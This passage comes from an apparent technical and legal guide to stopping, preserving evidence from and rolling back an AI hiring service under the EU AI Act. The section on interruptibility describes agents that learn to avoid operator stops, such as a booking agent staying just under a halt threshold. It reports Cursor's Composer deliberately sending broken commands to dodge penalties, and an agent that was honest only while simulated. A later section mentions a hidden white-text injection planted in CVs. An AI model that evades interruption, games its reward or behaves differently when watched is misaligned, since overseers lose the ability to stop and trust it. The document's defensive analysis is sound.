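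The Act does not define "continue to learn". A provider that retrains its model every three months on recruiters' decisions has the same feedback loop, only slower, but might argue that its system doesn't learn between releases. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules more generally. Until the standards or a court settles this, it would be safer to treat retraining on a system's own results as learning, however rarely it happens.

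Freezing the updates stops the gap from growing, but after a freeze on the 14th night, applicants with career breaks would still lose two points each. The provider therefore needs to know how large the gap is before it decides whether to stop the service as well. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page says that monitoring after a system goes on the market is key to dealing with the risks of continued learning in time. The daily test on a fixed set of CVs can measure the gap if somebody compares its results over months.

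### How a stop becomes training data

Suppose the service halts and some applicants in the queue get no answer before their vacancies close. If the pipeline records them as turned down, the next version will be trained as though employers had rejected them. These errors may also be concentrated in one group. If the overseers stopped the service because nurses' scores looked wrong, many of the applicants falsely recorded as rejected will be nurses.

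A system that acts on its own might learn to avoid being stopped. For example, a provider might train a booking agent with a reward for every completed interview booking, while overseers interrupt it whenever it books more than 50 interviews at once. Because interruptions reduce its reward, the agent may learn to book 49 at a time, even if nobody intended it to evade control.

Leaving interrupted tasks out of the training data is the obvious remedy, but it can go wrong, as Cursor found with its model Composer. Composer sometimes sent its tools a command they couldn't carry out, and Cursor discarded those examples. The model then learned to send broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would never receive a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying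 questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

Neither case involved a human stop, but the booking agent could learn the same trick. If interrupted tasks never count against it, it benefits from getting itself interrupted when a task is going badly.

### Orseau and Armstrong's definition

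The best-known theory of this problem is in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce its average reward for working outside to about 0.5 (ignoring the trip out), so it learns to stay inside, even though its operators wanted it to carry boxes.

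"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another policy such as "stop moving". The agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy becomes as good in the long run as the best policy for the task without interruptions. It should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

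Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with a value for each action in each situation, or state. The value estimates the total future reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. After each step, the method moves the value of the action it has just taken towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

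Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

Orseau and Armstrong show why this matters with an example that uses a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1.8. It can also take a route with a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 2. However, this route passes through a state where operators may force the agent to take an action with no reward, which reduces the total to 1.5. If operators interrupt at least half the trips, the average is 1.75 or less, and staying put looks better.

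Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so the agent learns the lower value and avoids the place where operators can stop it. Q-learning's target uses the best action in that state even when the agent was forced to take another, so the agent still learns a value of 2 and keeps using the route. A small change prevents Sarsa from learning to avoid interruptions. When an interruption occurs, the modified target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

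The proof depends on the agent ignoring some interruptions at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place may never find out what it could have done there. In one of the paper's schedules, the agent obeys with probability 1 − c/log(t) at step t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop commands at its millionth step. A smaller c reduces this share but slows exploration. A stop that sometimes fails by design seems unlikely to satisfy Article 14, so a provider would have to make every stop work and give up part of the proof's guarantee.

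"Safe" also has a narrower meaning in this theory than in the AI Act. It concerns only what the agent learns, so an agent could meet the definition and still leave interview bookings half finished. Orseau and Armstrong mention scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 am every night, as a separate problem that may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for them by winding down its tasks. The CV service's nightly version change is an interruption of this kind.

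### Several learners at once

Agents can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical case of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this prevents the interruptions, so Adam is afraid to brake even when he needs to because of snow.

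When several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the original definition no longer works well. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions. The agents must still keep trying every action in every state, and interruptions must not affect how an agent updates its values after a given action in a given state.

Agents that can observe every agent's actions meet these conditions if they use a suitable rule such as Q-learning, but agents that observe only their own actions may not. In the paper's counterexample, two agents earn a reward when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. Suppose the second agent picks 1 except when it explores, which it does in 10% of rounds by choosing at random, so it picks 0 in 5% of rounds. If operators force it to pick 1 in 90% of rounds, it picks 0 in only 0.5%. Choosing 0 then earns the first agent a reward a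 tenth as often, and the first agent can't observe the cause.

The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to drop those steps from the training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works under their assumptions. Their agents still experience every action many times without an interruption, whereas Cursor discarded every broken command, so Composer never learned that sending one was bad. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce a bias.

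If the CV provider trained a separate booking agent for each of its three regions, and the agents shared some recruiters' calendars, halting one agent would free up slots for the other two. All three agents' training records should then show when the halt began and ended. The paper also points out that a malicious operator could use interruptions to teach another agent dangerous behaviour, so the provider should record who ordered each stop.

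### From small tables to language models

A later reply, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), shows that a method's response to interventions depends on the objective it pursues. Methods that simply maximise total reward take interventions into account and may learn to get round them. The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa had suggested that the response depended on whether a method learns about the policy it is currently following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy), but one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores interventions just as Q-learning does.

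In one of their experiments, an agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for a higher score. Before letting it act for real, a supervisor simulated its behaviour and stepped in if it cheated in the simulation. The agent trained with Q-learning cheated both in the simulation and in reality, and the supervisor caught it. The agent trained with evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep what raises the total reward, behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, although it received less reward, because the supervisor can tell from its failure that the reward is wrong.

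Ignoring interventions has a drawback too. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later moves random. Some methods left their off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both.

These results don't carry over directly to today's language models. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a limited number of states that the agent visits repeatedly, whereas a language model rarely sees exactly the same long text twice. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and noted that a network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into. Cursor trains Tab with policy gradients, which strengthen whatever behaviour led to a high reward. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safe. Policy gradients also optimise for total reward, so agents trained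 with them can probably learn to avoid interruptions, as agents trained with evolution strategies did.

A language model's training data also includes text about shutdowns, so the model can reason about a shutdown it has never experienced. Changing the learning rule wouldn't remove that knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent can't tamper with. This protects the stop mechanism, but the booking agent could still learn to avoid setting off the alarm by staying at 49 bookings.

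Newer research sometimes uses "interruptible" in another sense. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests how well models perform when someone cuts them short or changes the task partway through an answer. It finds that a model that performs well under ordinary conditions may not do so after an interruption. This finding is useful for designing a pause, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from being paused repeatedly.

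For the CV service, the risk depends on the component. The scoring model rates one CV at a time and has little opportunity to influence whether anyone halts it, so the main danger is biased data. The provider can label every training record from a halt and leave out those the halt distorted, such as applications that expired in the queue. It can then train one version with the remaining records from the halt and one without them, and compare their scores on the same test CVs. The booking agent needs more care. Failures it caused should stay in the data and count against it, and staff should check whether its behaviour clusters just below the level that triggers a stop.

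## Preserving logs and state at the moment of interruption

Staff can check how the booking agent behaved before a halt only if the records survive. Terminating an instance erases its memory, and replacing a faulty version removes what investigators will most want to examine. The engineer on duty has good reason to do both quickly, because the faulty version is rejecting people.

Article 73(6) of the AI Act deals with part of this conflict. It requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. But the provider may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" before telling the authorities if the alteration could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

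### Whether the ban covers an urgent rollback

The ban's wording probably doesn't cover a rollback meant to protect applicants. The ban applies to investigations, whereas replacing a faulty version to end the harm is a corrective action, which Article 20 requires immediately. It would be odd if Article 73 made the provider wait.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is stricter and requires prior notice of any change that could harm the assessment. The factors to consider include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Going back from version 212 to version 211 changes the software and configuration of the component at fault. Even a plain halt changes some settings, since the engineer sets the target number of instances to zero.

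Even under the stricter reading, the provider only has to inform the authorities and doesn't need their permission or a reply. A message with the time, the version and the planned change would probably be enough, and the provider can write most of it in advance. Finding the right recipients may take longer. The provider must report an incident to the authority of each member state where it occurred, or where the deployer has its business if the provider doesn't know the location. A fault in the CV service could therefore involve a dozen authorities. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to that office instead.

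Saving a copy first removes most of the conflict under either reading. If the provider keeps a working copy of version 212, with its settings and memory, investigators lose little when the provider replaces that version on the live instances. The copy may still lack evidence that nobody thought to save, such as signs of a hardware defect in one region. The provider could therefore also keep three instances of the faulty version, one per region, cut off from applicants and the network, which would reduce its capacity by 5%.

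The copying need not prolong the harm either. Closing the gateway and letting the leases expire stops the scores within about a minute, and the halted instances still hold their memory. The provider can then send the notice, make the copies and replace the version. The copying delays only the return to service. If an intruder controls the instances, however, the provider may have to cut the network or the power before it has saved anything.

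### Which incidents the provider has to report, and when

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last of these matters most for the CV service. The European Commission would limit this category to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and gives as an example a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. Marking down career breaks could qualify, because it would mostly affect women. The wrong note about nursing diplomas might not qualify, because it affects only one hospital.

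The provider has to report the incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". An infringement can be widespread if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based. A fault in a version shared by 400 employers could easily reach that many countries. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is uncertain whether fair hiring counts. The provider would do best to plan for two days, which is feasible because it may send an incomplete first report.

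Employers have to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the employer. The employer would then have to investigate a system whose instances and versions it can't reach.

The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but as of early December there is no sign of one. The start date of the duty itself is also unclear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, as in the Act's original timetable, but the requirements for systems like the CV service now start in December 2027. A provider that has to halt its system before then would lose little by acting as if Article 73 already applied.

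### What the logging rules require

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

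Six months is a short time to keep logs when a fault develops slowly. Suppose the model starts to mark down people with career breaks in January and somebody notices in September. A provider that deletes its logs after six months has none from before March, so it can't show when the problem began or which version was the last without it. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but that describes how the system was built and tested, not what it did on a particular night in January.

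Logs also leave out much of what an investigator needs. A log entry may show that version 212 gave application 48213 a score of 58. To find out why, somebody has to run version 212 again, but Article 12 doesn't require the provider to keep that version's weights. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. But the contents of the instances' memory will usually be gone by the time such an order arrives.

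Two draft standards add some detail. The European one, prEN 18229-1, belongs to the same family as the draft on human oversight. Its public enquiry opened on 28 May 2026, DIN published an edition a week later, and publication of the final standard is planned for 30 May 2027. The other, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is the draft international standard on AI system logging, number 24970. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft. In mid-November, the project page for the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed the European version as a final draft. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one connects it to the Act and can create the presumption of conformity.

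The public part of prEN 18229-1, hosted by the standards seller iTeh Standards, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, but it doesn't have to allow every score to be replayed. For a service that changes every night, this verification is possible only if each log entry identifies the version that produced it.

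The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an "event", so the log of a halt should record the three instances that never confirmed it as well as the 57 that did. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A hiring decision is hard to reverse once somebody else has the job, so the CV service may need to keep its logs for longer than six months.

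The ISO/IEC draft lists "status snapshots" as possible log contents, including the state of the model and which components are active. It also requires documentation of what the system does when the log's memory is full. This requirement is easy to neglect and matters most in an emergency, when a failing service may write thousands of error messages a minute. If new entries overwrite the oldest ones, they first erase the record of how the incident began.

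Human interventions trigger logging under the draft, so the stop order should appear in the log. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft, the entries for an error should cover the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps. Such a log would give investigators much of the history of a halt, but not the contents of an instance's memory.

### What disappears first

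The provider should save the most perishable things first. For the CV service, the order is roughly this.

| What to save | When it disappears | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in progress | When the instance ends, often 30 seconds after the order | Write each task's last completed step to a database outside the instance |
| The model's working memory | When the request or the instance ends | Pause the instance and copy its memory |
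| Persistent memory | At the next write or correction | Block writes, then copy the database |
| Routing and configuration | During the stop, as engineers change settings | Export the settings before the first change and log every later one |
| The exact version | When the deployment tool deletes old versions | Copy the weights, prompts, filters and program libraries |
| Random seeds | At once, unless the service logs them with each request | Log them routinely |
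| Inputs and outputs | When the log's retention period ends | Suspend automatic deletion |
| Training data since the last version | When the pipeline cleans or merges it | Copy it with the labels that show which version influenced it |

Routing and configuration settings are the easiest to lose, because people overwrite them when they stop the service. An hour after the halt, the control plane shows a target of zero instances, a closed gateway and suspended scaling. It may no longer show that one region was still on version 211 when the complaints began. The stop command can start by running a script that exports all settings, which takes seconds.

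However, the stop command shouldn't depend on saving the logs and state. If the script has to finish before the gateway closes, a full disk could keep a faulty system running. The provider should always close the gateway first and treat a failed copy as a loss of evidence.

A language model often picks each word partly at random, and a number called the random seed determines the sequence of random choices. If the service logs the seed for every request, someone can later repeat the same choices, which would not be possible from the other items in the table alone.

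### How much the working memory takes up

For each token in a conversation, a language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in every layer of the network, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. This store is most of the model's working memory. Its size per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A head is one of the parallel units in a layer that relate tokens to one another. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, which is the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B:

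2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

Now suppose the provider uses such a model for a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions. Each of the 60 instances has 20 conversations open, 1,200 in all, and each conversation is 10,000 tokens long. The working memory comes to:

1,200 × 10,000 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 3.9 TB

Storing that much is cheap, about 80 euros a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. The bigger problem is the time needed to copy it. Each instance holds about 66 GB, so at 1 GB a second the copy takes over a minute. With Kubernetes' default wait of 30 seconds, the control plane would end the program before the copy was half finished. The provider therefore has to lengthen the wait or pause the instances instead of terminating them.

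In most cases it can save the text instead. The model computes its working memory from the text's tokens, so anyone who has the text and the exact model version can recompute that memory, at least approximately. A token's number fits into 4 bytes, so the same 1,200 conversations take up 48 MB. This fails when the memory itself is at fault, for example if a bug has mixed one applicant's conversation into another's, because the recomputed memory would not contain the fault. A reasonable compromise is to save the text of every conversation and the full memory of three instances, which takes up about 200 GB.

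### Copies that contradict one another

If the provider copies parts of the service at different moments, the copies may be inconsistent. Suppose it copies an instance at 12:00:00, before the instance has decided on application 48213. A second later, the instance rejects the applicant and puts a letter in the mail queue. The provider copies the queue at 12:00:03. The two copies contain a rejection letter but no record of an instance issuing it, so an investigator might suspect an intruder or a second fault.

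Copying everything at exactly 12:00:00 would solve this if all the clocks agreed. But they may differ by a second, as in the lease calculation, and a message can cross a data centre in a millisecond.

Chandy and Lamport solved the problem in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) without using clocks. Their algorithm works for any group of programs that send one another messages over channels, provided that each channel delivers everything in the order in which it was sent. It uses a special message, the marker, to separate what happened before the snapshot from what happened after it:

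1. Any program can start. It saves its own state and then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. When another program receives a marker for the first time, it saves its own state at once and notes that the channel the marker came through was empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels.
3. From then on it records whatever arrives on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives there too. The recorded messages were in transit at the time of the snapshot.
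4. The snapshot is complete when every program has received a marker on every incoming channel.

Suppose the mail queue in the example starts the copying. It saves its state, which contains no letter for 48213, and sends a marker to the instance. Before the marker arrives, the instance rejects the applicant and sends the letter. It then receives the marker, saves its state with the letter marked as sent, and sends a marker back. The letter reaches the queue before that marker, so the queue records it as in transit. The combined copy is consistent and shows one letter, sent but not yet received. If the instance had sent the letter after its own marker, the letter would appear in neither copy.

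The service may never have been in the recorded state at any single moment, but Chandy and Lamport proved that it could have been. The recorded state is reachable from the state in which the snapshot began, and the state in which the snapshot ended is reachable from the recorded one. The snapshot therefore never shows a message as received but not sent. Programs keep working while the algorithm runs. Apache Flink, widely used software for processing streams of data, takes its regular checkpoints with a variant of the algorithm.

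The provider may not need this algorithm after a full halt, because nothing changes once the gateway has closed and the last messages have arrived. Copies made at 12:05 and 12:20 will agree. The algorithm is useful when part of the service keeps running, for instance when the provider has held only the automatic rejections and wants to save the state before changing anything else.

A marker-based snapshot can also fail in an emergency, because a hung instance doesn't pass on markers. The three silent instances would keep the snapshot from ever completing, so the provider would have to set a time limit, copy their memory from outside and label those copies as uncertain. Recruiters' calendars belong to other companies, which won't forward markers either. The provider can only compare its own records with the calendars', using the request identifiers it already needs to avoid duplicate bookings.

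### Why saved inputs may not reproduce an output

Suppose the provider has saved everything in the table. An investigator loads version 212, enters the CV from application 48213 with the same settings and seed, and gets a score of 61, above the cut-off of 60, where the log shows 58. This can happen even if nobody has altered the log.

The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Its researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the model would always pick the token it rated most likely. All 1,000 answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The answers were all the same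 for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001, so the order of addition affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and common software splits its sums differently depending on the batch's size. The answer to one request can then depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything written afterwards may differ.

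A CV processed at peak load may have shared its batch with a dozen other requests, but an investigator who replays it on a quiet test machine runs it in a batch of one. Few services log which requests they processed together.

Thinking Machines also showed that a provider can avoid the problem by rewriting the main calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the model ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. With a slowdown like that of the improved version, the CV service would need about 97 instances to do the work of 60. It could get by with fewer if it used the slower method only where a score can lead to an automatic rejection.

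How much this matters depends on the output. A model that writes a page of assessment before it gives a score has hundreds of places where its text can diverge. If a model calculates the score directly, the results will usually differ only in the last decimals, which affects an applicant only if the score is very close to the cut-off. Different chips or a newer software library can also change the rounding, so the provider should log which chips and library version it used.

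The provider should save the original output rather than rely on regenerating it. A replay is still useful evidence if the investigator repeats it, say 200 times with batches of different sizes. If the score is 58 in 30 of the replays and 61 in the rest, the log is credible and the applicant got the lower score by chance. If no replay scores below 75, something is missing from the saved copy or somebody has changed the record.

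### Protecting the evidence from its owner

The provider holds most of the evidence and has the strongest motive to alter it, because the logs may show, for example, that staff ignored an alarm for two days. The ISO/IEC draft includes integrity checking, which verifies that log data is complete and that nobody has tampered with it.

A hash chain is a common way to make changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody later changes the score for application 48213, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

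The chain alone doesn't stop the provider from changing an entry and recomputing all the later fingerprints, so the provider has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. If the CV service sends one to every employer each hour, the provider would have to persuade 400 companies to swap theirs to rewrite anything older than an hour. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the applicants, but it can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it or reveal events that the system never logged.

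Access rights also help prevent engineers from deleting something by mistake during the emergency. The people who run the service shouldn't be able to delete its logs. Copies from an incident should be kept in storage where they can't be changed until a set date, under an account that the deployment tools can't use. VDE's summary describes rules like these on who may read, write or delete logs.

Dividing the logs between the provider and the employers also protects the logs, because each side can check the other's part. The provider knows which version produced a score and how the instances behaved. The employer knows what score it received, what the recruiter decided and when the applicant got the letter. Neither has the full record, but if the provider's log shows a score of 61 and the employer's shows 58, somebody has to explain the difference.

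For this to work, both sides need to record the same application number and keep their clocks roughly in agreement. The instructions for use should specify both, since Article 13 requires them to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider also has to ask for preservation quickly, because recruiting software may delete rejected applicants' records on a schedule, and an employer that has stopped using the service after a scandal may be slow to help. A prepared notice asking all 400 employers to suspend deletion for the affected dates could go out with the message to the authorities. If another company's model reads the CVs first, that company holds a third set of logs, which the provider can count on getting only if the contract requires it.

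### Personal data in the saved copies

A copy of the service saved when it is halted contains many CVs, which include names, addresses and career histories and sometimes reveal an illness or a trade union membership. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. Possible future use is a weak justification for keeping 3.9 TB of conversations.

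Investigating a serious incident is a much stronger one, because the AI Act requires it. The GDPR's right to erasure also has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. If an applicant whose CV is in the incident copy asks for deletion, the provider can probably keep the CV in that copy and delete it everywhere else. The exceptions cover only what the investigation needs, and it will be hard to argue that it needs every conversation on all 60 instances, which is another reason to save the full memory of only three.

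The ISO/IEC draft allows for de-identification. Replacing each name with a code is an obvious precaution and does little harm to an investigation as long as somebody keeps the key separately, but removing other details can destroy evidence. If the provider strips out gender, nationality and the dates of career breaks, nobody can find out whether the system discriminated on those grounds. It is better to keep those fields, encrypt the copy and restrict access to a few named people.

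The provider may also lack the authority to make the copy. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data for another usually has to follow that company's instructions, and the CV provider would normally be handling data for each employer. If the contract requires deletion after 90 days and doesn't mention incidents, the engineer on duty has to work out during the incident whether keeping a copy is legal. The contract should allow incident copies in advance, limit who can open them, and set a deadline for deciding whether to delete them or keep them longer.

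## Rolling back to an earlier version

Once the provider has frozen the updates and saved a copy of the faulty version, it can replace that version with an older one. A rollback takes minutes or hours, while a repair might take weeks, and the older version has already worked with real applicants. But conditions may have changed since then. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an uncertain state counts as unsafe, so an old version isn't a safe state merely because nobody complained about it last month. It is a safe state only if it doesn't contain the fault, it fits the present data and connected software, the provider has closed its known security holes, and there are enough machines to run it.

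An old version can have the same fault as the new one if the cause lies outside the model. In August 2025 Anthropic changed the software that runs its models, and for 56.5 hours some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 were worse than usual. According to the company's notice, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic undid the change for that model and then found that the older Opus 4.0 had the same problem, so a customer who had gone back to the older model would have gained little.

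Rolling back to an old version can reopen security holes. Suppose applicants discover that they can get a high score by adding a line of white text on a white background that tells the model to give them one. The provider blocks the trick with a filter in version 205. Rolling back to version 193 would remove the filter, and the trick would work again. The provider can run the old weights behind the new filter, but that combination is new and needs its own test.

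Capacity is the simplest condition to check. If the old version takes 20% longer to process each CV, the service needs 72 instances at peak load instead of 60. If the old version depends on a type of chip or a software library that the provider has since stopped using, it may not start at all.

### Knight Capital's rollback

It is harder to tell whether an old version still fits its surroundings, and a mistake can be very expensive. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made such a mistake on 1 August 2012. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

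Knight's order router received customers' orders, split each one into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on the function would have kept sending orders without stopping, but nothing switched it on.

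In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set, which now switched on the old Power Peg code on those seven servers too.

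In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. The SEC doesn't say when staff removed the new code, so it is unclear how much of the loss the rollback caused.

The old code had been harmless for nine years because no order carried the flag. When Knight restored that code, flagged orders were still arriving, so it would also have had to stop them to undo the release completely. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, and the SEC criticises Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do that. Knight also missed a chance to catch the problem before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 e-mails, starting at about 8:01 am, with the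 error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had set these e-mails up as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The CV service could make the same mistake with any field in a request. Suppose that from version 200, employers' software gives experience in months instead of years. Version 193 would read 60 months as 60 years. Giving the months field a new name avoids this, because the old version would report a missing value instead of misreading one. The provider should also run a few hundred of the day's applications through the old version before using its scores.

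### Finding the last known good version

The last known good version is the most recent one with evidence that the fault is absent. This may not be the previous night's version, because the fault may be weeks old by the time somebody notices it. If each test takes an hour, testing a month of nightly versions one by one takes more than a day.

Repeatedly halving the range of suspect versions is much faster. Suppose the provider knows that version 182 was good and that version 212 is bad. The first bad version is then one of the 30 from 183 to 212. The provider tests one in the middle. If it is bad, the fault began there or earlier, and if it is good, the fault began later. Either result rules out about half the candidates, and the provider repeats the process on the rest. Since 2⁵ is 32, five tests are enough for 30 versions.

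| Test | Version | Result | Where the first bad version can be |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Bad | 183 to 197 |
| 2 | 190 | Good | 191 to 197 |
| 3 | 194 | Bad | 191 to 194 |
| 4 | 192 | Good | 193 or 194 |
| 5 | 193 | Good | 194 |

The provider can restore version 193. Searching a full year of nightly versions would take nine tests, assuming the provider has kept them all. If it keeps only one a week, it may have to go back up to six nights further than necessary.

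The method relies on a test that can detect the fault. If the fault affects 3% of CVs, a bad version has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing a test on 100 CVs. If the fault began with version 183, the provider runs all five tests on bad versions, and the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The provider would then restore a version that wrongly rejects people. With 300 CVs per test, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 0.05%, so the larger test is worth the extra computing.

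Halving also assumes that the fault stayed once it appeared. If it came and went, the search still ends with a version that passed followed by one that failed, so the provider can restore the one that passed. But the fault may have begun earlier than the failed version, which matters when the provider works out which applicants to look at again.

Several faults at once can be more misleading. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tool Claude Code to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so people described very different symptoms. The model's weights hadn't changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*,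 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March 2026 to reduce delays, and on 26 March it released a bug in the way the tool stored earlier work for reuse. It reversed the first change on 7 April but didn't finish fixing all three problems until 20 April.

It is safer to search separately for each symptom and to repeat every test after each repair. Someone who searched for "the version where quality dropped" might well have settled on the 4 March change, reversed it and wrongly expected the complaints to stop.

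### When the fault built up gradually

When a model drifts, no version is clearly the first bad one. In the earlier example, the gap between applicants with and without career breaks grew by 5% a night. The provider can detect that gap only by comparing later versions with a fixed reference, such as the version it originally assessed.

The provider first has to decide how large a gap it can accept. Suppose version 212 marks these applicants down by 4 points and the provider sets the limit at half a point. The gap has to shrink by a factor of eight, and going back n nights divides it by 1.05ⁿ:

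n = ln 8 / ln 1.05 ≈ 42.6

The provider has to go back 43 nights, to version 169. In practice it wouldn't know the exact growth rate, so it would find the version by testing. Halving still works, because once the gap rises above half a point, it stays above half a point. If the test can measure the gap only to within 0.1 of a point, the result may be off by about four nights, so version 160 would be a more cautious choice.

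Version 160 lacks the last 52 nights of training, though, so it may not recognise a new nursing qualification, for example. At some point, the missing training does more harm than the rollback prevents. If every stored version has either too large a gap or too little recent training, the provider can restore the least bad one with automatic rejections turned off, ask recruiters to read every CV with a career break, and start on a proper repair.

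### What has to go back together

Restoring only the weights puts the old model into the current system, a combination that may never have run before. Schnurr distinguishes changes to the model, to the system around it (such as tools and prompts), to safeguards (such as filters and thresholds), and to human oversight. Whoever rolls back a system has to consider all four kinds of change.

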